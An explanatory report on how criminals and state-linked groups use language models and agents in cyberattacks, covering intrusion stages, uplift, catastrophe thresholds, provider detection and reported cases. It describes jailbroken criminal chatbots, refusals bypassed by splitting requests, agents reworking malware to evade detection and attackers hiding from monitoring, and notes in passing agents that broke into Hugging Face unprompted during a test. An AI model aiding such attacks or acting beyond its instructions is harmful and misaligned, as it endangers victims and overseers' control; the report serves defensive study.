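# Criminal and state use of AI in cyber operations, and what it shows about the risk of catastrophe

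## Intrusions, AI assistance and the meaning of catastrophe

Criminals and governments have broken into computer systems for decades. Since early 2024, AI companies, government agencies and incident responders (specialists who investigate breaches) have published many cases in which the attackers used AI. Some attackers used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as assistants that write text and code on request. Others used AI agents, which are language models that use tools and choose their own next steps towards a goal.

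These cases may point to a growing potential for catastrophe, or they may show only that AI gives existing attackers incremental help with the theft, spying and extortion they already practised. Which is right depends partly on how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and published definitions differ by a factor of a hundred or more. It also depends on counting only misuse by people, which excludes incidents in which an AI agent attacked systems unprompted. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a 2026 test, but nobody had instructed them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

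### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer system, and it usually happens in stages. Marlow Cold Storage, a company invented for this example, keeps frozen food for supermarkets in a dozen warehouses. It has 400 employees and controls its freezers with software on the office network.

The attacker first studies Marlow from outside to learn who works there, who supplies it, and which of its computers can be reached from the internet. Much of this reconnaissance is reading, which a language model can do quickly and in many languages. A model can turn staff profiles and job adverts into a list of likely targets. An agent can examine a thousand companies this way and pick out the weakest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the company that makes Claude, describes a Russian espionage operation that used AI to identify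 email and remote-access systems and to build target lists from public sources.

The attacker next has to get in, through either people or software. In a phishing attack, Marlow's payroll clerk receives a message that appears to come from the bank and types a password into a false page. A model can write that message fluently in the local language and fit it to the clerk's job. To get in through software, the attacker needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit, which is the code that uses it. Marlow may have left an old flaw open for months after the software's maker published a repair. More rarely, the attacker has a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the maker when someone first exploits it. Finding flaws and writing exploits has long required specialists, who are scarce, so AI help here could matter a good deal.

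The clerk's laptop holds little of value, so the attacker has to spread through the network, collecting more passwords, until they reach the server that controls everyone's accounts. Every company's network is different, and a human intruder can take days to work out a new one. A chatbot can explain what a configuration file means, but an agent can also read the file itself, decide what to try, try it and interpret the result, with a human checking only occasionally. The attacker must also stay hidden. Anthropic found that the Russian operators had agents check their malicious software against security products and rebuild any version that a product detected.

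How the attacker uses this access depends on their aim. A thief copies the customer records and contracts, and AI helps find the valuable parts of several hundred gigabytes of files. A saboteur wipes the servers or switches off the freezers, and a model could help an outsider understand industrial software that few hackers know. A criminal usually ends by demanding money to unlock Marlow's files or to keep them off the internet. A model can draft the demand, estimate from the stolen financial records what Marlow can afford, and negotiate.

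AI that speeds up one stage of an attack allows many more attacks only if that stage takes up much of the work. Suppose the operation against Marlow takes 100 hours of skilled work, including 10 for reconnaissance and 55 for spreading through the network. An AI system that did the reconnaissance instantly would leave the attacker with 90 hours of work. One that cut the spreading to five hours would leave 50, and the attacker could hit twice as many companies in a year. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) uses this idea of bottlenecks. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, assembled a set of representative attack chains, and asked experts to estimate the resources attackers had needed for each phase in historical cases. AI could make the most difference in the phases that required the most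 resources.

Running a whole attack unattended is harder for AI than helping with individual steps. An agent that must complete 20 steps, with a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at each, finishes about 36 per cent of the time if it cannot recover from a mistake. At 99 per cent per step it finishes about 82 per cent of the time, so a modest gain in reliability can turn a poor attacker into a dependable one. Early in 2026 the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis by independent experts, still found that AI played its largest role in the preparatory stages, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* reports that agents in research settings had issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in an operation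 and failed to recover from simple errors. That assessment is now out of date, because in November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe was the first attack that AI ran from end to end, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

### Who attacks, and what they want

Criminals want money. They care little what Marlow stores, but they need the company to stay in business long enough to pay, which gives them some reason to keep the damage reversible. Spies want information and usually continued access. A spy interested in Marlow's contract to feed an army would do best if the company never noticed the intrusion. Saboteurs want things to stop working. Hacktivists attack for a political cause and want attention, which they can often get from a leak or a short outage.

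Spies and saboteurs mostly work for governments. Investigators can rarely prove this, so they usually speak of a "state-linked actor", meaning a hacking group that they judge to work for a government or in its interest. Espionage, sabotage and crime can overlap. Access that a spy gained to read mail can later be used for sabotage, and some groups steal for profit as well as for the state.

AI may be making an attack's sophistication a less reliable clue to who is behind it. Investigators used to treat sophisticated work as a sign of a well-funded state team. Anthropic argues that this no longer holds, citing a hacktivist with stolen access keys and several individual criminals. Each sustained campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. The company chose these cases as its most notable and says they are not typical misuse, so they are better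 evidence of what a lone attacker can now do than of what most attackers are doing.

The risk of catastrophe depends on attackers' motives as much as on their skill. A criminal gang that learned how to shut down a country's cold storage would have little to gain from doing it, and a spy who did it would expose their access. The most direct route to very large harm is an attack by people who want destruction or who misjudge how far the attack will spread.

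### Uplift

Uplift is the extra harm an attacker does with AI, beyond what the same attacker would have done without it. Anthropic uses the term in nearly this sense, as the additional harm with AI compared with the harm without it. OpenAI applies a similar test in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A risk qualifies for OpenAI's closest tracking only if it is "net new", meaning attackers could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools and no frontier AI.

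Under this definition, uplift depends on what the attacker could have done without AI. Suppose an experienced gang used a chatbot at every stage of the intrusion at Marlow. If the gang would have got in anyway with last year's template and its usual tools, uplift is close to zero, however prominent AI was in the investigation. If the attacker was a novice who could not have got past the login page without the chatbot, uplift is the whole loss. Counting the attacks that involved AI therefore does not measure uplift.

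Nobody observes *H*₀. Investigators see only the attack that happened, so they have to estimate *H*₀ from what similar attackers managed before, or from experiments that compare people with and without AI. The result also depends on the choice of baseline. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example, and with that baseline every later advance counts as new. An AI company deciding whether to ban a user has to compare its model with its rivals' models, because the attacker may switch to one of them. The uplift from one company's model can then be small even where the uplift from AI as a whole is large.

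Uplift also has several dimensions. Anthropic looks at three of them:

- Speed is how fast an attacker gets from one stage to the next. In one breach that the company traced to the ShinyHunters extortion group, the intruders went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
- Scale is how many victims an attacker can handle at once.
- Depth is how far they get inside each victim and how much they can do there. The Russian operators spent several days reconstructing the design of a drone's vision system from stolen software.

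A fourth dimension is the number of people able to attack at all, which describes attackers as a group rather than any individual attacker. A tool that doesn't help experts may still turn thousands of novices into passable intruders.

A rough sum shows why it helps to keep these apart. Yearly losses are approximately

*N* × *a* × *p* × *L*,

where *N* is the number of attackers, *a* the attempts each makes in a year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *L* the average loss when it does. Take 1,000 attackers who each make 20 attempts, with a 5 per cent success rate and an average loss of $200,000. That gives 1,000 successful intrusions and $200 million in losses. If AI doubles the number of attackers and also doubles their attempts, losses rise to $800 million a year, which is a serious increase in crime. The average intrusion still costs $200,000. For a single incident to cost $1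 billion, the loss would have to be 5,000 times the average. Greater speed and more attackers do not bring that about unaided. It takes much greater depth, or a way for one attack to strike thousands of victims together.

### Two thresholds and a yardstick

Of the two published definitions that put a number on "catastrophe", OpenAI's sets the higher bar. OpenAI's framework defines "severe harm" as an outcome in which thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or in which the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. The company set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it acknowledges that many risks fall below it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company announced in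 August that it was rewriting the framework after concluding that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached its critical threshold for cyber capability.

The lower bar comes from SB 53, a California law formally titled the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), which places duties on the developers of the largest AI models. It counts a risk as "catastrophic" if a developer's model could foreseeably and materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly's bill analysis (2025) adds that the $1 billion must be damage to property or loss of property, and that the harm must come from a single incident. The law also lists the ways the harm could come about. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the one for hacking as a cyberattack "without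 meaningful human intervention". An attack that people steered with AI's help would not clearly fit that wording, even if it did enormous damage.

NotPetya falls between the two. In June 2017 this malicious program spread from the servers of a small Ukrainian software company to businesses around the world. The White House blamed the Russian military and called the attack the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, as Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reported. The attack was meant to destabilise Ukraine, according to the American account carried by Insurance Journal (2018), but the damage went far beyond that country. The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million, and the drug maker Merck had to borrow HPV vaccine from a US government stockpile after its production stopped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations,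 an American think tank.

The usual figure for NotPetya's total damage, about $10 billion, is a White House estimate. The losses that companies themselves disclosed are much smaller. The security firm Cybereason had counted $1.2 billion when the Council on Foreign Relations reviewed the year, with more still to be reported, and later disclosures by six of the largest victims add up to nearly $2.3 billion. All of these figures exceed California's $1 billion threshold, provided that lost revenue and repair costs qualify as loss of property, which is open to argument. OpenAI's threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars, which would take at least 20 such attacks even at $10 billion each. NotPetya involved no AI agent or chatbot, so a capable state could already cause an event above the lower threshold without them. AI could add to the risk only by making such events larger, more frequent or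 available to weaker attackers.

Many smaller attacks can also add up to very large losses over a year. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, some six to eleven times NotPetya's worldwide cost, spread over a great many incidents. If AI tripled that, the added losses would be between $114 billion and $218 billion a year, in the region of OpenAI's threshold, without a single incident that California would call catastrophic. OpenAI's framework requires the harm to be immediate or beyond remedy, which hardly describes a slow rise in fraud and extortion. But it also treats a model that greatly increases the volume of existing attacks as a route to severe harm. Whether the evidence points to catastrophe therefore depends partly on whether one counts only single disasters or also yearly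 totals.

Many small intrusions can also become one large event when the victims share a dependency. The Council of Economic Advisers noted that firms' risks rise together because they share vulnerabilities, and that damage can spread from the first victim to linked companies. NotPetya reached its victims through a shared supplier. Anthropic's investigators saw a similar structure in 2026, when suspected ShinyHunters affiliates breached one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Stealing data does not shut down operations such as ports. An attacker would need both the intent to disable the customers' machines and the ability to do so, which access to a supplier's data may not provide.

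## How AI use by attackers is detected and reported

An attack like the one on Marlow Cold Storage leaves traces in several places, and no single investigator sees all of them. An AI company may have the attacker's prompts, while Marlow's servers record some of what the intruder did. The malicious program and the attacker's own computer may hold more evidence. Published cases draw on different traces, so the strength of their evidence varies considerably.

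### What each investigator can see

An AI company has the most direct evidence that an attacker used AI, because the attacker's requests pass through its service. If the attacker runs an agent, the company can also see the tool calls, which are the commands the model sends to other software, and often their results. It can then follow parts of an intrusion almost as they happen. A company's published account of misuse it found this way is called a provider report.

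Anthropic has a much harder time seeing what happened to the victim. In a discussion of propaganda campaigns, it acknowledged that it cannot see what happens once an operation goes live, and that it relies on public reporting and other companies' data to find out. In hacking cases, it sometimes has only the attacker's word. For example, intruders at one energy company claimed they could control the car chargers in customers' homes, and Anthropic reported this as a claim. Stolen access keys also limit what Anthropic can see, because the attacker's requests look like the key owner's.

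A provider also can't see what attackers do once they switch to another provider's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who use different models at different points in an operation. If they use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, there may be no provider monitoring them. According to SiliconANGLE, Google's analysts reported in September 2026 suspected activity by an allegedly China-linked group that ran open-weight models inside hacked cloud accounts, which kept its prompts away from commercial monitoring.

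An incident responder at Marlow, by contrast, could work out when the intruder got in and which files were taken, but would rarely find the prompts, and so would have to infer AI use from the intruder's behaviour. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, covers software in which AI agents plan and run several stages of an attack. It advises defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity. But speed is ambiguous evidence of AI use, because hackers were using ordinary automated scanners long before chatbots existed.

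Victims usually know less than responders about whether an attacker used AI. Proofpoint, which sells email security, surveyed victims of ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. Its *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) says 65 per cent of them "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective. Victims can tell whether a message was convincing, but they seldom know whether AI wrote it, and they have no AI-free version of the same attack to compare it with.

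Malware analysts look for signs of AI in the code. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), analysts expressed "high confidence" that criminals had used AI to find a zero-day and write the exploit for it, although they did not think the model was Google's Gemini. The exploit script had a textbook layout, many tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot for the code. The analysts also noted that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the targeted program's logic, a kind of error that language models are good at spotting.

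Evidence of AI use is firmer when the malicious program itself contacts a model. Google's analysts also examined PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. But a program's code doesn't reveal whether any criminal has used it. Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project* recounts how the security firm ESET announced that it had discovered AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be a New York University research project. Code analysis can also miss AI use if the attacker tidies up the script.

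Sometimes an attacker's mistake gives investigators access to the attacker's own files. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from the security firm Cisco Talos, draws on prompt logs and configuration files that attackers left behind. Even this evidence has gaps. One operator hijacked other people's computers to generate cryptocurrency. The records showed up to 582 machines at work and payments arriving, so the scheme clearly succeeded. The operator's servers used AI throughout, but none of the recovered conversations linked it to the hijacking tools. In a separate bulk-email operation, the logs contained a series of political messages that a model had drafted, but no proof that anyone had sent them.

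In other cases Cisco Talos could not tell whether the person was a criminal or a security tester, who attacks systems with the owner's permission and uses many of the same tools. The method also finds only attackers who make mistakes, and they may well be less skilled than the rest.

Government agencies can combine all these kinds of evidence, including reports from victims who would never go public, but they often publish very little of it. In its December 2026 alert, CISA said that it had observed and responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. It did not say how many incidents there were or how many of the attacks succeeded. The alert also refers to publications by the FBI, Britain, Canada, Google and Microsoft about similar tools. Some of these may describe the same incidents, so adding up their figures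 could count some incidents more than once.

### From a flagged account to a published case

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains how Anthropic processes hacking cases. Automated safeguards or the company's investigators find a suspicious account, and the team summarises what its user did. It matches the summary to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and gives the user a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the threat the person poses, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. Because the team adds these parts rather than multiplying them, someone who has built working malware can score highly without a known victim.

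A single request is rarely enough to identify an attacker, since a student and a thief might both ask for help with a network scanner. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach that looks for patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges. Companies can also learn of cases from outsiders. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project.

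OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study of a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, shows the later stages. The users wrote phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese and worked on malicious software. To identify them, OpenAI compared the accounts with security firms' published findings. At least one email address used to register an account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Some of the code overlapped with malware known to the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity, which Volexity had traced to a group it calls UTA0388. The targets included Taiwan's chip industry and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party, which fitted the interests of Chinese intelligence. OpenAI disabled the accounts, gave technical details to industry partners and published the case.

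Investigators usually attribute attacks by accumulating clues of unequal strength. A shared email address is strong evidence, while language is weaker. Cisco Talos, for example, was confident that the cryptocurrency operator spoke Turkish, but less confident that they were in Turkey. Criminals sometimes supply the evidence themselves. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a separate case study about Russian-speaking malware developers, investigators tied ChatGPT accounts to criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups.

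These clues may not identify the person giving the orders. OpenAI wrote only that the phishing operation had hallmarks "consistent with" work for Chinese intelligence. Anthropic similarly described its attribution in the Russian espionage case as consistent with public reporting that linked the operators to a group known as Midnight Blizzard. An attribution that draws on earlier reports is not fully independent confirmation of them, even if later writers cite it that way.

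Volexity had studied UTA0388's attacks from the victims' side, without access to the group's prompts. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a passage in which Volexity was highly confident that the group used language models but conceded that "no single data point can provide conclusive evidence". Volexity pointed to nonsensical decisions, the variety of the campaigns and their pace, which reached 26 phishing emails in three days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*. A person could easily send that many emails in three days. But OpenAI separately saw the operators leave implausible contact details in their email signatures, which fits the pattern of odd decisions. Together, the two accounts are much stronger evidence than Volexity's inference alone.

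The case also shows that a provider may be unable to tell what its users do with another company's model. The operators had looked into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, and OpenAI could not establish whether they went ahead. A user banned by one company can sign up with another, so companies have good reason to share what they find. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the firms that agreed to exchange information on threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

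### Which cases reach the public, and why

Many attackers never appear in provider reports because nobody caught them or because they ran an open-weight model. Others are caught but left out of the analysis. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 banned accounts, chosen because they contained enough detail to classify, and accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk they measured. Companies also choose the most interesting cases to write up, as Anthropic acknowledges doing for its September 2026 report. If a company bans 800 hackers in a year and describes the eight strangest, its readers learn about only 1 per cent of the cases, probably the least representative ones.

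Reports undercount attackers because some go undetected, and they make the average attacker look too advanced because novel cases are more likely to be reported. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models and points to their extra safeguards as the reason. That may be right, but the finding covers only misuse the company could detect.

Money also affects what gets published. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, from Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, says of AI providers' reports, "It is marketing". Lack of trust holds back sales of AI to businesses, and a report lets a provider show that it noticed an attack and stopped it. Providers have less reason to publicize the attacks they missed. For security firms, a frightening threat helps to sell protection. Forrester still thinks defenders would be foolish to ignore provider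 reports, because nobody else has this view of attackers. A provider's commercial interest is a reason for some suspicion about which cases it chooses and how it describes them, but not a good reason to discard the prompts it holds.

Critics also complain that provider reports give outsiders too little to check. According to The Stack, security specialists objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise for its November 2025 case. These are traces, such as web addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can search for on their own networks.

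The companies have reasons for withholding details. Guru and colleagues anonymised their data so that readers could not identify the attackers, and they say Anthropic passes technical indicators to partners in government and industry. Google Threat Intelligence Group withheld the name of the software that contained the zero-day and worked with its maker on disclosure. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators for several cases, which addresses part of the criticism. Indicators can help confirm an intrusion, but they can't show that AI carried it out, because the evidence for that is mostly in prompts that only the company can read.

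### The 80 per cent ransomware figure

A count of AI use by attackers can be badly wrong when nobody has evidence about the individual attacks, as one withdrawn paper shows. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks, or 80.83 per cent, came from attackers who used AI. Two of its four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk.

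The authors judged which gangs used AI, then counted every attack by those gangs, whether or not the attack itself involved AI. The 2,272 attacks they counted are exactly the 2024 total for eight gangs.

| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled | Source cited for the gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | General CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | General CISA advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | None |
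| Akira | 314 | Yes | Article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | None |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | General CISA advisory |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes | General CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security firm's account of stopping the gang |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Security firm's page on one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes | Security firm's article on the gang's use of AI |

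The denominator, 2,811, also appears to be wrong. The paper presents it as all the ransomware attacks recorded in 2023 and 2024, but it is exactly the 2024 total for the ten gangs in the paper's table. Attacks by every other gang seem to be missing. All ten gangs come from the paper's own list of "AI-associated" groups, so applying that list consistently would have given a result of 100 per cent.

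The result also depends heavily on how the paper labelled a few gangs. Without LockBit's label, the share of attacks classed as AI-powered falls from 81 to 52 per cent. Akira's label rests on a prediction about 2025, which is not evidence of what the gang did in 2024. Judging by their titles, only the source cited for FunkSec is about a gang already using AI, and FunkSec accounts for less than 3 per cent of the attacks. The paper even classed NotPetya, which dates from 2017, as AI-powered.

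The claim became stronger as it was repeated. The body of the paper attributes the attacks to gangs that used AI, but according to its summary, AI drove 80 per cent of them. In September 2025, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, on a security news site, that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the figure came from "comprehensive, real-world data".

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many of the gangs, called the findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He objected that the paper had, without evidence, described almost every major gang as using AI. MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note saying it was being updated. It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Michael Siegel, a co-author, replied that the main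 points were that AI use in ransomware was growing and that someone should find a way to measure it. Both points are reasonable, but neither supports the 80 per cent figure.

### Questions to put to any case

By September 2026 Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, thought it safe to assume that all attackers were using AI in some capacity, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. On that assumption, the withdrawn paper's method would class every attack as AI-enabled. Asking what AI did in a particular attack, and what the evidence for it is, is more useful. Prompts, recovered logs and programs that contact a model are strong evidence. Coding style and speed are weaker evidence, and a gang's general reputation is hardly evidence at all.

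A tally of AI-enabled hacking would include cases that are not known to have harmed anyone. In one, a Portuguese-speaking operator whom Cisco Talos studied, possibly a legitimate tester, had a model try about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. In another, Google Threat Intelligence Group believes it may have found the criminals' zero-day before they could use it.

To judge uplift, or whether an attack would have succeeded without AI, it helps to know whether its methods were already public. OpenAI saw only well-documented techniques in the UTA0388 case, so the group could probably have attacked the same targets without AI, though with clumsier emails and slower coding. Uplift is harder to judge for novices. Cisco Talos found that someone who barely understood programming had used a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. That looks like substantial uplift,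 but the person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions and might have got a ready-made tool from someone else.

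## 2023 to mid-2025: AI as an assistant to hackers

From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 until mid-2025, attackers mostly asked language models for text, code and explanations, then carried out the attacks themselves. The AI companies that studied this use concluded that it made attackers more productive without giving them new abilities.

### Chatbots for criminals

By 2023, criminals were advertising their own chatbots. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes a growing market for them on underground forums. Sellers promoted FraudGPT on Telegram as having no limitations, and WormGPT as an "uncensored" model that could write malware. Some of the products were jailbroken models, meaning that someone had bypassed their training to refuse harmful requests.

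Buyers of a jailbroken model got fewer refusals, but a jailbreak doesn't add to the model's knowledge of hacking. Google relied on adverts and press reports, which show what sellers promised, not how well the products worked. The use the press reported was modest. Criminals used WormGPT to write more persuasive emails for business email compromise, a fraud in which the criminal poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment.

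Hackers hardly needed a special product to write phishing emails. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues found it easy to overcome most mainstream models' refusals to write them (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). A good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, which a model cannot see.

### The first state-linked cases

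In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that five state-linked groups had used OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), its analysts began with computer infrastructure they already associated with known hacking groups, and shared what they found with OpenAI. OpenAI then closed the groups' accounts, as it reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

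| Group | Linked to | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding defence experts and organisations; drafting likely phishing text; understanding published vulnerabilities |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails; app and web code; research on how malware avoids detection |
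| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts and debugging; likely phishing text |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; questions about intelligence agencies; fixing code |

Most of these requests supported work that the groups were already doing. Emerald Sleet, for example, had been impersonating universities and charities to get experts on North Korea to share their views, and a model could help it write those emails. Crimson Sandstorm had a model draft a message to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. Salmon Typhoon used the models much like a search engine. When the group asked for code that looked malicious, the model refused.

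OpenAI judged that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what attackers could already do with public non-AI tools. This judgment about uplift came from earlier tests of GPT-4 with outside security experts, and OpenAI found the groups' activity consistent with those tests. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft measured how much time the groups had saved or compared their attacks before and after they adopted AI. Microsoft described AI as "another productivity tool" for attackers, and the two companies had found no significant attacks that used the models they monitored closely.

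Microsoft and OpenAI's method was better at confirming that a known group used AI than at counting the groups that did. Microsoft was tracking 160 state-linked groups at the time, so the five it named were about 3 per cent of them. Some of the others may have used OpenAI's models from infrastructure that Microsoft did not recognise.

### More groups, similar requests

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that the company disrupted more than 20 operations between the start of 2024 and October, including propaganda and spam networks as well as hackers. The company had seen no "meaningful breakthroughs" in attackers' ability to create substantially new malware.

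One of the hacking groups, SweetSpecter, was probably based in China and had targeted OpenAI itself. It emailed malware to OpenAI staff while posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails sent to work addresses. After a tip from outside, the company found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the phishing campaign. Their users had asked about known vulnerabilities, how to break into a car maker's systems, and which subjects would interest government employees. OpenAI concluded that they had gained nothing they could not have found in public sources.

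CyberAv3ngers, a group reportedly affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, had more dangerous targets. In late 2023 it broke into industrial controllers at a water authority in Pennsylvania and disrupted water services in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days. The group asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial devices and for lists of equipment used in Jordan, most of which it could have found with a search engine. Its attacks often succeeded because operators had left weak or default passwords in place, so the chatbot saved it some searching but didn't remove a serious obstacle. OpenAI (2024) reported that another Iran-based group, STORM-0817, used ChatGPT to debug unfinished malware, write a basic tool for collecting Instagram data and translate LinkedIn profiles into Persian.

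Google's study of its Gemini chatbot, published in January 2025, covered many more groups. The research took place during 2024, a spokesperson said, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. Google's analysts looked at the Gemini activity of government-backed hacking groups they already tracked, and found users from more than 20 countries.

| Country | Groups using Gemini | Typical use |
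|---|---|---|
| Iran | More than 10 | Heaviest use overall; phishing material, research on defence organisations and published vulnerabilities |
| China | More than 20 | Research on targets; scripts and troubleshooting for moving deeper into a network |
| North Korea | 9 | Research on targets, help with malware, job applications |
| Russia | 3 | Little use, mostly harmless; some rewriting of public malware |

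The Chinese groups' questions resembled those of an IT administrator trying to automate routine work. Google judged them malicious mainly because it knew who was asking. The North Koreans' questions about salaries and cover letters would also have looked ordinary from anyone else. Google connected these questions to a scheme in which thousands of North Korean workers take remote jobs under false identities and send their wages to the government.

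These figures cover only Gemini, and the use of AI in general may differ. Google did not know why Russian groups used Gemini so little. The groups may have preferred other Western models or Russian ones, or they may have run models on their own computers to avoid monitoring.

Gemini refused many openly malicious requests. Attackers who tried to jailbreak it mostly copied public prompts, and these attempts failed. One group asked for a program to flood websites with traffic and gave up when Gemini refused. But Gemini helped with smaller tasks. It gave a North Korean group several versions of code for recording from a webcam. It also gave another North Korean user short pieces of code for detecting whether a program was running on a virtual machine, a check that malware can use to hide from analysts. Refusals work less well when an attacker asks for one harmless-looking part at a time.

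Google found that attackers using AI were working faster and at higher volume but had not developed new capabilities. It compared AI's usefulness to skilled hackers with that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two toolkits hackers had long used.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), which covers cases up to March 2025, provides the best evidence from this period that AI's help to hackers was not purely incremental. It describes a person with limited coding skills who began with a simple script generator and, with Claude's help, built a graphical program for creating malware that evades detection. Anthropic thought that such malware would normally take more expertise, so Claude may have greatly increased what this person could do. However, Anthropic never confirmed that anyone had used the malware, and a program that looks advanced may fail against a real target.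 The company also could not confirm that a more skilled user, who was collecting leaked passwords for security cameras, had got into any cameras.

In June 2025 OpenAI published ten more cases and labelled two of them as cyber operations. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who used ChatGPT to refine and debug Windows malware. *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) reports that accounts tied to two Chinese groups sought help with vulnerability research, scripts and translation. These were much the same tasks as in February 2024.

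The fake job applicant schemes had changed more. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had seen suspected North Korean operators use ChatGPT to invent applicants one at a time, but now they were trying to generate tailored CVs automatically from job adverts. They also used the model to answer interview questions in real time and to write messages recruiting Americans to take delivery of company laptops. OpenAI could not tell how many applications had succeeded.

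### A test of AI-written phishing

Provider reports could not measure uplift directly, but researchers can measure it for a single task, and phishing is one of the easiest to study. In 2024 Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through university flyers and mailing lists, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but did not know that the researchers would record whether they clicked on a link.

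| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts, the same for the whole group | 54% |
| Written by AI for each person | 54% |
| Written by AI for each person, with human checks | 56% |

For the AI-written emails, a program searched the web for each participant, compiled a profile and had a model write a message based on it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases. The researchers did the same work by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes per person. The automated version cost about four cents per email.

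A spammer who switched from the generic email to the AI version would get more than four times as many clicks. An attacker who already wrote careful emails might not get more clicks, but would save a lot of time.

The experiment was too small to show that AI matched the experts. With about 25 people in a group, a result of 54 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 72 per cent. The experts also sent everyone in their group the same email, while the AI tailored each message, so the test did not compare AI with an expert's best work on each target. The program also had an advantage because participants had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates from the same number of people, so it does not independently confirm the result.

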